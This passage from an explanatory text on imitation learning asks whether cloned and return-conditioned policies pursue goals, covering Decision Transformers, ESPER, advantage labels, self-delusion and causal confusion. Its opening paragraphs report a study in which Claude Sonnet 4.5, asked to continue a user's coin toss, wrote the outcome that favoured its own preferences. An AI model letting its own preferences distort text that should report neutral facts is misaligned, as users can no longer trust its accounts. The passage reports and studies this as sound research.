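Instruction tuning changes how much weight the mixture gives to each character. Kang and colleagues describe the pretrained model as able to take on whichever personality fits the context, while the tuned model has much the same personality in every context. When nearly all the weight is on one character, the mixture's behaviour looks much like that of a single agent.

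Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that the simulator view largely survives this change. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they think that further training mainly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from those the network learned in pretraining. In support, they cite *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which reports that characters inside several tuned models differ mainly along one pattern of internal activity, which separates the Assistant from the others. Marks and colleagues add that the same axis exists in the pretrained versions. Without the usual chat formatting, a tuned model can still behave like a pretrained one. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 an unformatted request for a poem about cats, it continued the text as if the request were part of a data file.

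But Marks and colleagues also report a result that a pure simulator shouldn't produce. They wrote a user message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of its favourite tasks if a coin came up heads and one of its least favourite if it came up tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The bias held up across 50 variants, while the pretrained version typically gave each side about 50%. A model that was only simulating the user would have treated the coin as fair, so something like the Assistant's preferences had affected the user's text.

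The Assistant also seems to persist when the model plays someone else. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that when a tuned model takes on a role, its internal activity keeps a core associated with the Assistant. Characters in stories it writes lack that core. So a tuned model playing a pirate is probably closer to the Assistant pretending to be a pirate than to a fresh draw from the mixture.

This makes it harder to tell a simulated goal from one that the system has. With the fruit clone, we could start a new episode or edit the history and watch the preference change. If the same character appears in every conversation and its preferences influence even the lines the network writes for other people, the goal will look stable under those tests, whether or not the network still represents it as somebody else's. Marks and colleagues say their evidence doesn't settle whether goals exist outside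 the characters. They expect that much heavier post-training would give such goals more opportunity to develop, although they hadn't noticed their account of the Assistant becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

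## Whether asking for a high return makes a policy pursue it

A clone of many demonstrators can act like any of them, so developers can try to steer it towards the most successful ones. Return conditioning does this by asking the policy for a high return. At our first junction, that was enough to get the robot to the dock nearly every time. A policy that responds to a request for an outcome looks much closer to seeking outcomes than a plain clone does.

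### The Decision Transformer

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned each recorded episode into a sequence with three entries for every step $t$: the *return-to-go* $\hat{R}_t$, the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$, in that order. The return-to-go is the total reward still to come, $\hat{R}_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$. One of the operator's good trips would become "1, corridor, forward, 1, junction, left", and a bad one "0, corridor, forward, 0, junction, right".

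A transformer reads the most recent steps (30 of them in most of the Atari experiments) and predicts each action from what came before. For button presses and other discrete actions, the loss is the cloning loss with the returns as an extra input:

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid \hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \dots, \hat{R}_t, s_t).$$

Chen and colleagues also tried having the network predict the states and returns, but it didn't play any better.

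Nobody knows the return when the policy acts, so the user supplies a target. After every action, the program subtracts the reward received from the target. If the target is 10 and the first action earns 3, the network receives a target of 7 at the next step. The network doesn't search ahead or compare the results of different actions.

Asking for a high return can produce a policy far better than its demonstrator. In one test, the agent passes through a room with a key, an empty room and a room with a door, and is rewarded at the door only if it picked up the key. Chen and colleagues trained agents on 10,000 episodes of random actions, which succeed about 3% of the time. The Decision Transformer succeeded in 94.6% of its attempts and a plain clone in 1.6%. CQL (conservative Q-learning), a reward-based method that learns from recordings by making cautious estimates of each action's long-run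 return, succeeded in 13.3%.

The Decision Transformer's returns rose and fell with the returns that Chen and colleagues requested. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, they could even get scores higher than any in the recordings by asking for them.

### Which action usually preceded this return?

The network learns the answer to a question about the recordings: in this situation, which action usually preceded this return? Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to write out the answer that a flexible enough network reaches with unlimited data:

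$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\, \frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}.$$

Here $g$ is the requested return and $\beta$ is the policy that made the recordings. The formula takes $\beta$'s probability for each action and raises it if the action was followed by $g$ more often than usual. At the junction, the probability of a left turn becomes $0.8 \times 1/0.8 = 1$. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula for policies that receive several target returns at once.

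An outcome-seeking agent instead needs to know which action leads to the highest return on average. In the corridor, where every action has a fixed result, both questions have the same answer. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, use a small gambling task where the answers differ. One action always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose money on average. The recordings come from an agent that chose among the three at random.

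| Action | Share of all episodes | Chance of paying exactly 1 | Share of episodes that paid 1 | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Gamble | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | −2.5 |
| Worse gamble | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

A policy asked for a return of 1 copies the fourth column. It gambles a third of the time and averages $\frac{2}{3} \times 1 + \frac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) = -0.17$. That beats a plain clone, which would average about −2.17, but always taking the safe action would return 1. More data can't help, because the exact formula gives −0.17.

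Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a more extreme case. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.99, another gives 1 in 1% of tries and 0 otherwise, and the recordings contain both equally often. A policy asked for a return of 1 always takes the second action and averages 0.01, because only that action ever gave a reward of 1.

In that case the user could ask for 0.99 instead, but sometimes no request works. Suppose a good action gives a return of 1 nine times in ten and a bad one does so once in ten, with a return of 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the demonstrators took the bad action 90% of the time. Among episodes that returned 1, the two actions are equally common ($0.1 \times 0.9$ against $0.9 \times 0.1$), so a policy asked for 1 chooses each half the time. Asking for 0 makes it choose the bad action almost every time.

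### A condition for reaching a goal reliably

Paster and colleagues work out when a request can succeed every time. Let $I(\tau)$ be any label computed from a whole trajectory, such as its return, and let $z$ be the value the user asks for. They prove that a policy that remembers the whole episode will reliably reach a $z$ found in the recordings if and only if, at every step,

$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, I(\tau) = z).$$

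In words, the world must respond to each action with the same probabilities in the episodes labelled $z$ as in all episodes. A return of 1 fails this condition in the gambling task, because the gamble won every time in the episodes with that return but wins only half the time overall. In the corridor, a return of 1 meets the condition, because a left turn always leads to the dock.

Paster and colleagues originally claimed the result for policies without memory as well, but corrected it after other researchers found a counterexample.

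### ESPER

The theorem suggests conditioning on a label that doesn't carry any information about luck. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, builds such a label in three steps:

1. A network sorts the recorded trajectories into clusters.
2. Another network estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. A policy learns to predict actions from the situation and its cluster's average return.

The difficulty is in the sorting. The clustering network minimises

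$$-\beta_{\text{act}} \log p(a_t \mid s_t, I(\tau)) + \beta_{\text{adv}} \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t, I(\tau)),$$

where $\beta_{\text{act}}$ and $\beta_{\text{adv}}$ set the weight of each term. The first term favours clusters that help to predict the agent's actions. The second penalises clusters that help a separate network to predict what the environment does next. A cluster of winning gambles would reveal the result of the gamble in advance, so the penalty pushes wins and losses into the same cluster. In the gambling task, this leaves one cluster per action, with average returns of 1, −2.5 and −5. A policy asked for an average of 1 then always takes the safe action.

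Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and CQL on the gambling task and two games. In their version of Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly, except that it has a 20% chance of not blocking in the rightmost column. Half of the recordings come from an agent that plays only in that column and wins when the opponent fails to block. In the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, new tiles appear at random and the agent earns 1 for building a 128 tile. The table gives each method's best average return, and the maximum is 1 in every task.

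| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four score for return conditioning is doubtful. In the paper's table, return conditioning scores higher than CQL, but the text gives its score as no more than 0.2, which would make it much worse than CQL. A version with a simpler network scored 0.24. ESPER did best whichever figure is right. In 2048, the Decision Transformer did no better with all 5 million recorded steps than with 5% of them, as we would expect if luck in the labels was the problem.

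ESPER needs a network that can predict the environment fairly well, and its results can depend on the training settings. In a deterministic environment, it puts each trajectory in its own cluster and becomes ordinary return conditioning, so it can't fix a problem that arises even without randomness.

### Combining parts of different trips

Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate this problem with a small example, adapted here to a building. Half of the recorded trips start in the lobby and half in the loading bay. On half of the lobby trips, the operator drives to the canteen. On the others, the operator drives to a hub and always turns right, into the storeroom. Trips from the loading bay also pass through the hub, but there the operator always turns left, to the dock.

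A robot in the lobby should drive to the hub and turn left. The recordings contain both moves, but never on the same trip. If we ask the robot for a return of 1, the formula is undefined, because no trip from the lobby earned 1. If we ask for 0, the robot drives to the hub half the time. When it gets there, it has received no reward, so its target is still 0 and it turns right.

If we changed the target to 1 by hand at the hub, a policy without memory would reach the dock on half of its trips. A Decision Transformer could still fail, because its input includes the robot's earlier position in the lobby, and no recorded trip from the lobby turned left.

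Methods based on *dynamic programming*, such as CQL, avoid this problem because they estimate the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. The best move at the hub earns 1, so these methods give the hub a value of 1, and they give the same value to driving there from the lobby.

A neural network might still combine the trips by generalising, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated point moving around a walled area. In an easy version, the demonstrators' usual behaviour at the start led to places from which other recordings reached the goal. A return-conditioned network without memory did almost as well as the dynamic programming methods, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. When they added recordings that left the start in a different direction, the network without memory failed too. They conclude that it had succeeded in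 the easy version by falling back on the demonstrators' usual behaviour. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls combining trajectories "the central limitation" of Decision Transformers.

### When return conditioning works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a policy will come close to the requested return under three conditions:

- **Return coverage:** from every starting state, at least a share $\alpha$ of the recorded episodes earned the requested return.
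- **Near determinism:** each action has one usual result, and departs from it with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
- **Consistency:** the target falls by exactly the reward received, as it does in a Decision Transformer.

If an episode has $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the policy's average return falls short of the request by at most

$$\varepsilon \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right) H^2.$$

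With no randomness, $\varepsilon$ is 0 and the policy gets the return the user asks for, even if that is the best possible return. The guarantee weakens quickly as randomness increases. For ten-step episodes with a maximum return of 10, and a requested return that 5% of episodes earned, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unexpected outcome at each step allows a shortfall of up to 2.2. At one in a hundred, the limit is 22, which is more than the maximum return and so guarantees nothing.

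Return coverage can also be hard to satisfy. In one of their examples, where the environment is deterministic, the policy favours the better first action only if the user asks for a return of more than half the number of steps. In an episode of 20 steps, fewer than one recording in ten billion would have any given return that high, even though there are plenty of recordings of each single move, which are all that dynamic programming needs.

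These conditions fit the results on standard benchmarks, where dynamic programming usually did better than return conditioning. Return conditioning did well when trained on 25 good but not optimal human demonstrations of turning a pen with a simulated hand. Many of the benchmarks where Decision Transformers looked strong, including Atari games and simulated walking robots, also have little or no randomness, so they don't test whether a policy confuses luck with skill.

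### Keeping only the best episodes

A simpler way to use returns is to throw away the bad episodes and clone the rest. Chen and colleagues compared this with the Decision Transformer. On simulated robot tasks with plenty of data, cloning the top 10% scored 56.7 on average, against 56.1 for the Decision Transformer and 39.5 for cloning everything. In the Atari game *Breakout*, with much less data, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5 and cloning the top 10% scored 28.5, probably because a network can learn something about the game even from poor episodes.

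Filtering favours lucky episodes just as return conditioning does. If we keep only episodes with a return of at least $g_\rho$, the clone's policy becomes

$$\pi_\rho(a \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s)\, \frac{P(g \ge g_\rho \mid s, a)}{P(g \ge g_\rho \mid s)},$$

which is the return-conditioned formula with a threshold in place of an exact return. In the gambling task, a clone of the episodes that paid 1 also gambles a third of the time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' guarantee for filtered cloning accordingly requires a nearly deterministic environment too. A filter like Gato's, which kept episodes with at least 80% of the expert return, is therefore safest in tasks where the same actions reliably earn the same score.

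### Advantage labels for robots

Recent robot policies often condition on an estimate of how good each action was. The *advantage* of an action is the return we expect after taking it, minus the average return we expect from the situation. In the gambling task, the recorded agent averages −2.17, so the safe action has an advantage of 3.17, the gamble −0.33 and the worse gamble −2.83. If we label an action positive when its true advantage is above zero, only the safe action gets that label, and asking for it solves the task.

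Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence used this idea in *π∗0.6*. They first trained a *value function*, a network that estimates from the camera images and the instruction how many steps remain until the robot succeeds. They then trained their vision–language–action policy on all the recordings, good and bad, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra input. They labelled every human correction positive. The robot then practised, and they repeated the process with the new data. On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, successes per hour more than doubled. The robot's practice and the human corrections also contributed, so we can't credit the whole gain to the labels.

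Advantage labels can solve the problem of combining trips. In the building with the lobby and the loading bay, two thirds of the trips through the hub ended at the dock, so the hub has a value of 0.67 and the lobby a value of 0. Driving from the lobby to the hub and turning left at the hub therefore both have positive advantages. If we ask a policy without memory for positive advantages, it would make both moves, although no recorded trip includes both.

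They remove only part of the luck. Amin and colleagues' value function scores situations, not actions, so the estimate for an action has to use the situation that actually followed. This averages over what might happen later, but not over luck in the steps being scored. In the gambling task, a winning gamble would count as an improvement from −2.17 to 1 and get a positive label, so the policy would still gamble some of the time. A network that scores each action together with the situation could average over wins and losses. *ROVE* (2026) uses a learned critic to label sequences of actions for a humanoid robot, marking the top 30% as positive. Whether this removes the problem depends on how well the critic distinguishes good actions from lucky ones.

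With correct advantages, the new policy is mathematically guaranteed to be at least as good on average as the mix of people and earlier policies that produced the data, but it may not be close to the best possible policy.

Labels also contain ordinary errors. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, checked labels made in the style of π∗0.6 against human annotations of a robot stacking bowls. The positive labels were right 98.1% of the time, but 28.9% of the frames that deserved one did not get it. Wang and colleagues instead trained a network to judge directly whether one camera image shows progress over an earlier one, and fed its label into every layer of the part of the policy that produces movements. Their policy stacked the bowls in 90% of 30 attempts, against 56.7% for the best earlier method of this kind, and hung a key in 56.7% of attempts, against 33.3%.

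Wang and colleagues say that their labels measure progress on the task and are not calibrated estimates of advantage. A robot that grips a key badly and hooks it by chance has made progress, so the bad grip could get a positive label. A good test would offer the robot a reliable grip and a faster one that usually drops the key, then check whether it chooses the faster grip more often when the recordings contain more lucky successes.

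### What a return-conditioned policy lacks

A return-conditioned policy responds to a requested outcome, which a plain clone can't do. But to the network, a high return is just another input value. ESPER's Connect Four policy could lose as reliably as it won when Paster and colleagues asked it to. The policy could still be seeking outcomes, since an agent can pursue a goal that somebody else sets, as a taxi driver does with each destination.

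The policy treats the requested return as evidence about which action the demonstrator took, whereas the driver chooses an action for its effect. It gives extra weight to actions that demonstrators took often, whether or not they work well. When asked for a return of 1 in the gambling task, it acts like a typical demonstrator who got 1, and some of those demonstrators were lucky. In a predictable environment with good demonstrations, this can produce the same behaviour as choosing actions for their effects, so a high score there is little evidence of whether the policy is doing that or imitating.

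The difference also shows when the building changes. Suppose the operator turned left on all ten trips, so that every recording has a return of 1. If a pallet now blocks the left corridor, asking for 1 still favours a left turn, because no recorded trip went straight on. If the dock is dead instead, the robot gets no reward on reaching it, so its target stays at 1. A plain clone never receives this sign that something has gone wrong. But no recording shows a robot on the dock with a reward still to come, so what the robot does next depends on how the network generalises.

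An advantage-conditioned robot receives the same "Advantage: positive" before and after such a change. If its engineers let it practise in the new building, the value function can learn that left turns now fail, and the next version of the policy may take the long way round. The rats in Adams and Dickinson's experiment, by contrast, needed no further practice at getting food that had made them ill to start pressing less for it.

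## Self-delusion and causal confusion in cloned policies

A clone with memory might learn from outcomes without further training. It could try the left corridor, run into a pallet, and choose differently for the rest of the episode because the pallet is now part of its history. Self-delusion and causal confusion can both prevent this. In *self-delusion*, a model treats an action it chose itself as evidence about facts only the demonstrator knew. In *causal confusion*, a clone relies on a feature that accompanies the demonstrator's action but does not cause it. Either error can make a clone repeat an action that keeps failing, but they lead to different conclusions about whether the clone represents a goal.

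### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains self-delusion with a game. One of two closed boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, with equal odds for each box. Somebody tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. We train a clone on recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not the tip.

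The clone does well as long as it only has to predict the recordings. Once the expert opens box 1, it predicts a prize with probability 1, and it is always right because the expert knew where the prize was. When the clone chooses for itself, it picks a box at random, say box 1, because the recordings contain both boxes equally often. Its history now looks exactly like a recording in which the expert opened box 1, so it again predicts a prize with probability 1, although the true chance is one half.

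Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize, $a$ the box that the player opens and $o$ what the player sees inside. *Conditioning* on the action means updating on it as we would on anything else we observe:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The middle factor is the probability that the expert opens box $a$ when the prize is in box $\theta$. It belongs in the formula when we watch the expert. *Intervening* means setting the action ourselves, which statisticians write as $\mathrm{do}(a)$. The clone chose its box without the tip, so its choice carries no information about the prize, and the middle factor drops out:

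$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, illustrate the distinction with a farmer's sprinkler, which runs for different lengths of time in different seasons. We can infer something about the season from seeing that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes, but not from switching it on for ten minutes ourselves.

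A clone of several demonstrators learns the conditioning formula, because it weights each demonstrator by how likely that demonstrator was to take the actions so far. In this game, an expert whose tip was box 1 and an expert whose tip was box 2 act as different demonstrators, and the clone's own choice shifts the weights between them. A larger network or more recordings would only bring the clone closer to this formula, and Ortega and colleagues point out that the bias therefore remains however much data the clone has.

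### Three frogs in a row

Suppose the expert now opens the right box only 90% of the time, and the boxes are so dark that whoever looks inside identifies the contents correctly only 80% of the time. The prize stays in the same box for the whole episode, and there are several tries. The clone opens box 1 and sees a frog. The table shows how often a first try has this result in 1,000 episodes when the expert makes the choice, as in the recordings, and when the clone makes it at random.

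| First try: box 1, and a frog | Expert chooses | Clone chooses at random |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with the prize in box 1 | 500 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 90 | 500 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 50 |
| Episodes with the prize in box 2 | 500 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 40 | 500 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 200 |
| Share with the prize in box 1 | 69% | 20% |
| How often the expert would open box 1 next | 65% | 26% |

The clone learned from episodes like those in the "Expert chooses" column, so it opens box 1 again 65% of the time, while the correct figure is 26%.

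Choosing box 1 raises the clone's belief in that box (the probability its predictions imply) from 50% to 90%, and finding a frog there lowers it only to 69%. Each further choice of box 1 that yields a frog multiplies the odds on that box by 9 × ¼ = 2.25, where the 9 comes from the choice and the ¼ from the frog. After three frogs in a row the belief is 92%, while the correct update would have lowered it to 1.5%. The clone's update would be sound reasoning about the expert, because a person with a good tip who keeps opening the same box despite the frogs is probably right.

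Whether the clone ever recovers depends on which is more reliable, the expert or the view into the box. Suppose the expert is right with probability $p$ and the view with probability $q$, both above one half, and the clone is almost certain of the wrong box. It then opens that box with probability $p$ and the other one with probability $1-p$. The log odds on the wrong box change on average by

$$(2p-1)\log\frac{p}{1-p} - (2q-1)\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

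per try. This is positive whenever $p > q$, so with 0.9 and 0.8 the clone can stay with the wrong box forever. If the expert were right only 75% of the time, it would be negative, and the clone would eventually find the prize. A more skilled expert can therefore produce a clone that is worse at learning from its own mistakes.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, found sharp thresholds of this kind in a task with five levers, one of them correct, and noisy feedback after each pull. A small change in the reliability of the expert or the feedback could decide whether conditioning matched the expert after 2,000 pulls. In one setting where it failed, the learner kept pulling whichever lever it had happened to choose first, so it succeeded in one episode out of five. Conditioning worked over a wider range of feedback reliability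 when the expert was less reliable. The learner that used the intervention formula matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Both learners computed their formulas exactly, so poor training can't explain the failure.

### Learning to treat one's own actions as interventions

The cure is to leave the clone's own actions out of the update and keep their results. The policy becomes

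$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a_{1:t}), o_{1:t})\, \pi_\theta(a),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is what the expert does when the tip is $\theta$. There is a simple way to follow this policy. Draw a value of $\theta$ at random according to the current belief, then do what the expert would do with that tip. This is *Thompson sampling*, a well-known strategy for choosing among options whose payoffs are uncertain. After the frog, the clone imagines that the tip was box 2 in 80% of cases, and it opens box 1 with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

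Ortega and colleagues tested each formula in three runs of 20 rounds on a five-armed gambling machine. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert chose the best arm 60% of the time. With conditioning, two of the three runs settled on a wrong arm, and one of these chose the same bad arm in 19 of the 20 rounds. With interventions, all three runs chose the best arm in at least four of the last five rounds.

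The corrected clone explores, although the expert never needed to and the clone received no reward. This is as close as cloning comes to learning from outcomes in this game, but it isn't outcome-seeking. Even when the corrected clone assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 2, it opens box 1 one time in ten, because the expert chose the wrong box that often.

In realistic tasks we can't write the formula down, because we don't know what all the hidden facts are. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose a training procedure in which, at each step, the learner picks its own action and the world responds to it. The expert, who has the tip, then reveals what it would have done, and the learner is trained with log loss on the expert's action. They call this *counterfactual teaching*, because the expert's action never takes place. The learner also predicts the world's responses, again with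 log loss, which they call *factual teaching*. In the noisy game, the learner would see histories like those in the "Clone chooses at random" column of the table, and the expert would answer "box 1" in 26% of them.

Recordings alone can't supply these signals. If a recording begins with box 1 and the learner picks box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. We can't switch to a recording that begins with box 2 either, because the expert in that one had probably received a different tip. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered teaching this from recordings without assumptions about the hidden facts an open problem.

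Swamy and colleagues also tested trained networks on simulated running robots. In one task, the expert knew the target speed, but the learner could only see whether it was going too fast or too slowly. A plain clone did worse when it could see the last five steps. Learners that received the expert's corrections on their own runs did not decline sharply with the same history, and eventually used it to predict the expert better.

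### Tasks that reveal what the demonstrator knew

If the clone can see the tip, conditioning on its choice and intervening on it give the same predictions about the prize, because the choice adds nothing to what the clone already knows. Ortega and colleagues note that many observations are rich enough to identify the task, which limits self-delusion. The first screen of an Atari game identifies the game, for example, so Gato had little uncertainty about which task it faced. But when block-stacking tasks look alike at the start, a clone with memory could happen to move towards the green block and then treat that movement as evidence that it was in a green-block episode.

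Ortega and colleagues argue that asking a policy for a goal can cause the same error. Suppose the expert always opens the right box, but the lid of box 2 jams half the time. Then the prize is in box 1 in two thirds of the recordings that end with a prize. If we ask a clone for a prize, it acts as if the prize were in box 1 with probability two thirds, although our request doesn't change where the prize is. The error does no harm here because box 1 happens to be the better first choice. It does harm in the gambling task, where a policy asked for a return of 1 acts as if past luck would repeat.

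### Language agents that repeat themselves

A language model's own replies become part of the text it conditions on. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers, accepts the correction that there are tacos, and then says there are cheeseburgers again at the next question. In ordinary text, people who state what is on a menu usually know, so a statement that there are cheeseburgers is good evidence that there are, but not if the model made it up.

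Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found something similar in models that act over many turns. They tested three small models on eight tasks, including mazes and web shopping. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 points when it saw its full history and 64.9 when it saw only the last six rounds. In the mazes it scored 39.0 with the full history and 74.0 with the shorter one, even though the full history shows which routes it has already tried. Llama 3.1 8B also lost about ten points with the full history. GPT-4o-mini lost only 1.4 points on average and did better with the full history in web shopping.

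Wan and colleagues also examined *attention*, the weights a transformer gives to earlier tokens. When the models wrote the tenth token of a reply, for example, they gave unusually high weight to tokens around the tenth position of their earlier replies. This fits copying, but it is only a correlation, and cutting the history also removes other material that might distract a model. Stronger evidence comes from training Qwen3-8B to prefer the actions it had chosen with a short history to those it had chosen with a long one. Its average with the full history rose from 54.4 to 59.0, although the training used no reward from the tasks.

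None of this establishes that the models mistake their own actions for an informed person's. The models were also trained further after pretraining, so the results don't isolate the effect of cloning. We could test for self-delusion by giving a model the same history twice, telling it once that a player who knew the answer made the earlier choices, and once that the model itself made them without knowing the answer. A self-deluded model would make the same next move both times.

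### What self-delusion says about goals

The clone in the noisy game may well represent where the prize is, because it needs that variable to predict the expert. It may even use the variable to choose a box, which is as much of a goal as a clone normally has. Yet it becomes more confident as the frogs accumulate, and from the outside it looks like a policy that repeats one movement whatever the result.

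A clone that fails the pallet test may therefore have a simulated goal but draw the wrong conclusion from its own first turn. We can check by letting the expert make the first few choices of an episode and then handing control to the clone. The clone's inference from those choices is correct when the expert made them, so a self-deluded clone would usually then open the right box.

### The brake light

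de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a clone that learns to drive from camera images. If the images include the dashboard, they show a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The clone learns to brake when the light is on. A clone with the dashboard hidden from view learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well.

Suppose that in 1,000 frames of video the driver brakes once, for 20 frames in a row, and that the light shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" predicts 998 frames correctly. It is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends. But when a clone that has learned this rule drives, the light stays off until the clone brakes, and the clone brakes only if the light is on, so it never brakes.

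In this case the driver had no private information, because the pedestrian was in the picture. An exact clone would brake, since the recording contains a frame in which the light is off and the driver brakes for a pedestrian. But that is one frame in a thousand, so learning from it barely reduces the network's training error. More recordings can therefore fix causal confusion, but not self-delusion. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) nevertheless fits both errors into one mathematical framework, in which the road hazard is a hidden factor that makes the driver brake and also turns on the light.

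de Haan and colleagues tested the idea by adding the previous action to the input in five tasks. These were a small car on a hill, a simulated one-legged robot, and three Atari games in which a number in the corner of the screen showed the last button press. Clones without this extra information approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Clones with it needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In *Pong*, the extra information lowered the loss on recordings the clone hadn't trained on, but the clone scored worse when it played.

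They found the same pattern in a 2019 driving experiment by Dequan Wang and others in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, which compared a clone that saw the car's past positions with one that did not.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

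Collision figures varied a lot between runs, but the clone that predicted the demonstrations better drove worse on every measure.

### Finding the right cue

de Haan and colleagues found the true causes by trying out the alternatives. If the input has two features, a light and a pedestrian, there are four possible answers to what the driver responds to: neither, either one, or both. They trained a single network to imitate the expert under every such answer, by hiding the features that the answer excludes. They then ran the resulting policies and kept the answer that earned the highest returns. On the hill and the one-legged robot, this nearly closed the gap within tens of episodes, and it picked out the correct causes. It also worked on *Pong* and *UpNDown*, and helped on *Enduro*.

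They could also ask the expert what it would do in chosen situations, which worked on the two simpler tasks but not on the Atari games. Both approaches use information that the recordings don't contain. The first uses a little information about outcomes, enough to choose between policies that all learned by imitation. That choice is why the resulting driver stops for pedestrians, but the driver may still only be reproducing the demonstrator's reaction to them.

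### Copying the previous action

The previous action is often the best single predictor of the next one, since a driver who is braking now was probably braking a moment ago. A cloned policy can therefore learn to repeat its last action instead of responding to the scene, a failure that *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) named the *copycat problem*. In an example from *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), a car encounters a pedestrian, keeps doing what it was doing, and brakes late or not at all.

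Leaving the previous action out of the input doesn't solve the problem. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that clones commonly infer the previous action from a sequence of images, because two frames show how fast the car is moving. The 2020 paper's remedy greatly reduced copying on six simulated control tasks, but brought no significant gain when the clone worked from images.

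Copying the previous action can also come from self-delusion, as in the lever game, so the behaviour alone doesn't identify the cause. If a clone stops repeating itself when it can see the fact the demonstrator knew, both in training and when acting, the cause was probably self-delusion. The brake-light clone could already see the pedestrian, so it would need a different remedy.

### Wrong cues in robot policies

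Much larger robot policies still learn the wrong cues. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested π0.5, GR00T-N1.6 and Being-H0.5, which all score about 97% or more on a standard benchmark. In one simulated task, packing a fast-food order, every training episode began with two burgers on the table, and the operator packed one before moving on to the next item. When a test episode began with only one burger, the policies skipped it and reached for the fries. They had learned to treat a single remaining burger as a sign that the first step was finished.

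The researchers also trained the policies to pack a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink, and then asked them for fries followed by a drink. Success fell from an average of 52.5% to 5% for π0.5, from 57.5% to 15% for GR00T-N1.6, and from 52.5% to 0% for Being-H0.5. The policies tended to reach for the burger, since every training episode had begun that way.

In a third test, the training data had always paired "red" with a downward movement. When the researchers put the red object on top, GR00T-N1.6 picked the correct object in 5% of attempts. A random choice would have been right half the time, so the instruction clearly affected the robot, but apparently by triggering a movement instead of identifying an object. Every object and position had appeared in training, so the robot could probably make the necessary movements. Poor visual perception may have contributed, because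 the researchers found that small networks and low-resolution images also weaken a model's understanding of scenes.

In an experiment reported in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top of it. In the demonstrations, a white background tended to accompany the horizontal pull. On a white background the robot often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, which made that book fall, and it succeeded in 44% of attempts. After the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data, success rose to 84%. The robot could evidently learn the right movement but had attached it to the wrong cue. *What Matters, When?* (2026) still describes sensitivity to irrelevant visual details as unresolved in policies of this kind.

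Rebalancing gives the robot a better cue, but not necessarily a goal. The rule "if there is a book on top, pull vertically" and an aim of keeping things from falling would explain the improvement equally well. We could test which one the policy learned by putting a cup on top of the book. A policy that aims to keep things from falling, whether that aim is its own or simulated, should pull vertically if it recognises that the cup can fall. A policy that learned only about books might pull horizontally and drop the cup.

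## Compounding errors and recovery from unfamiliar states

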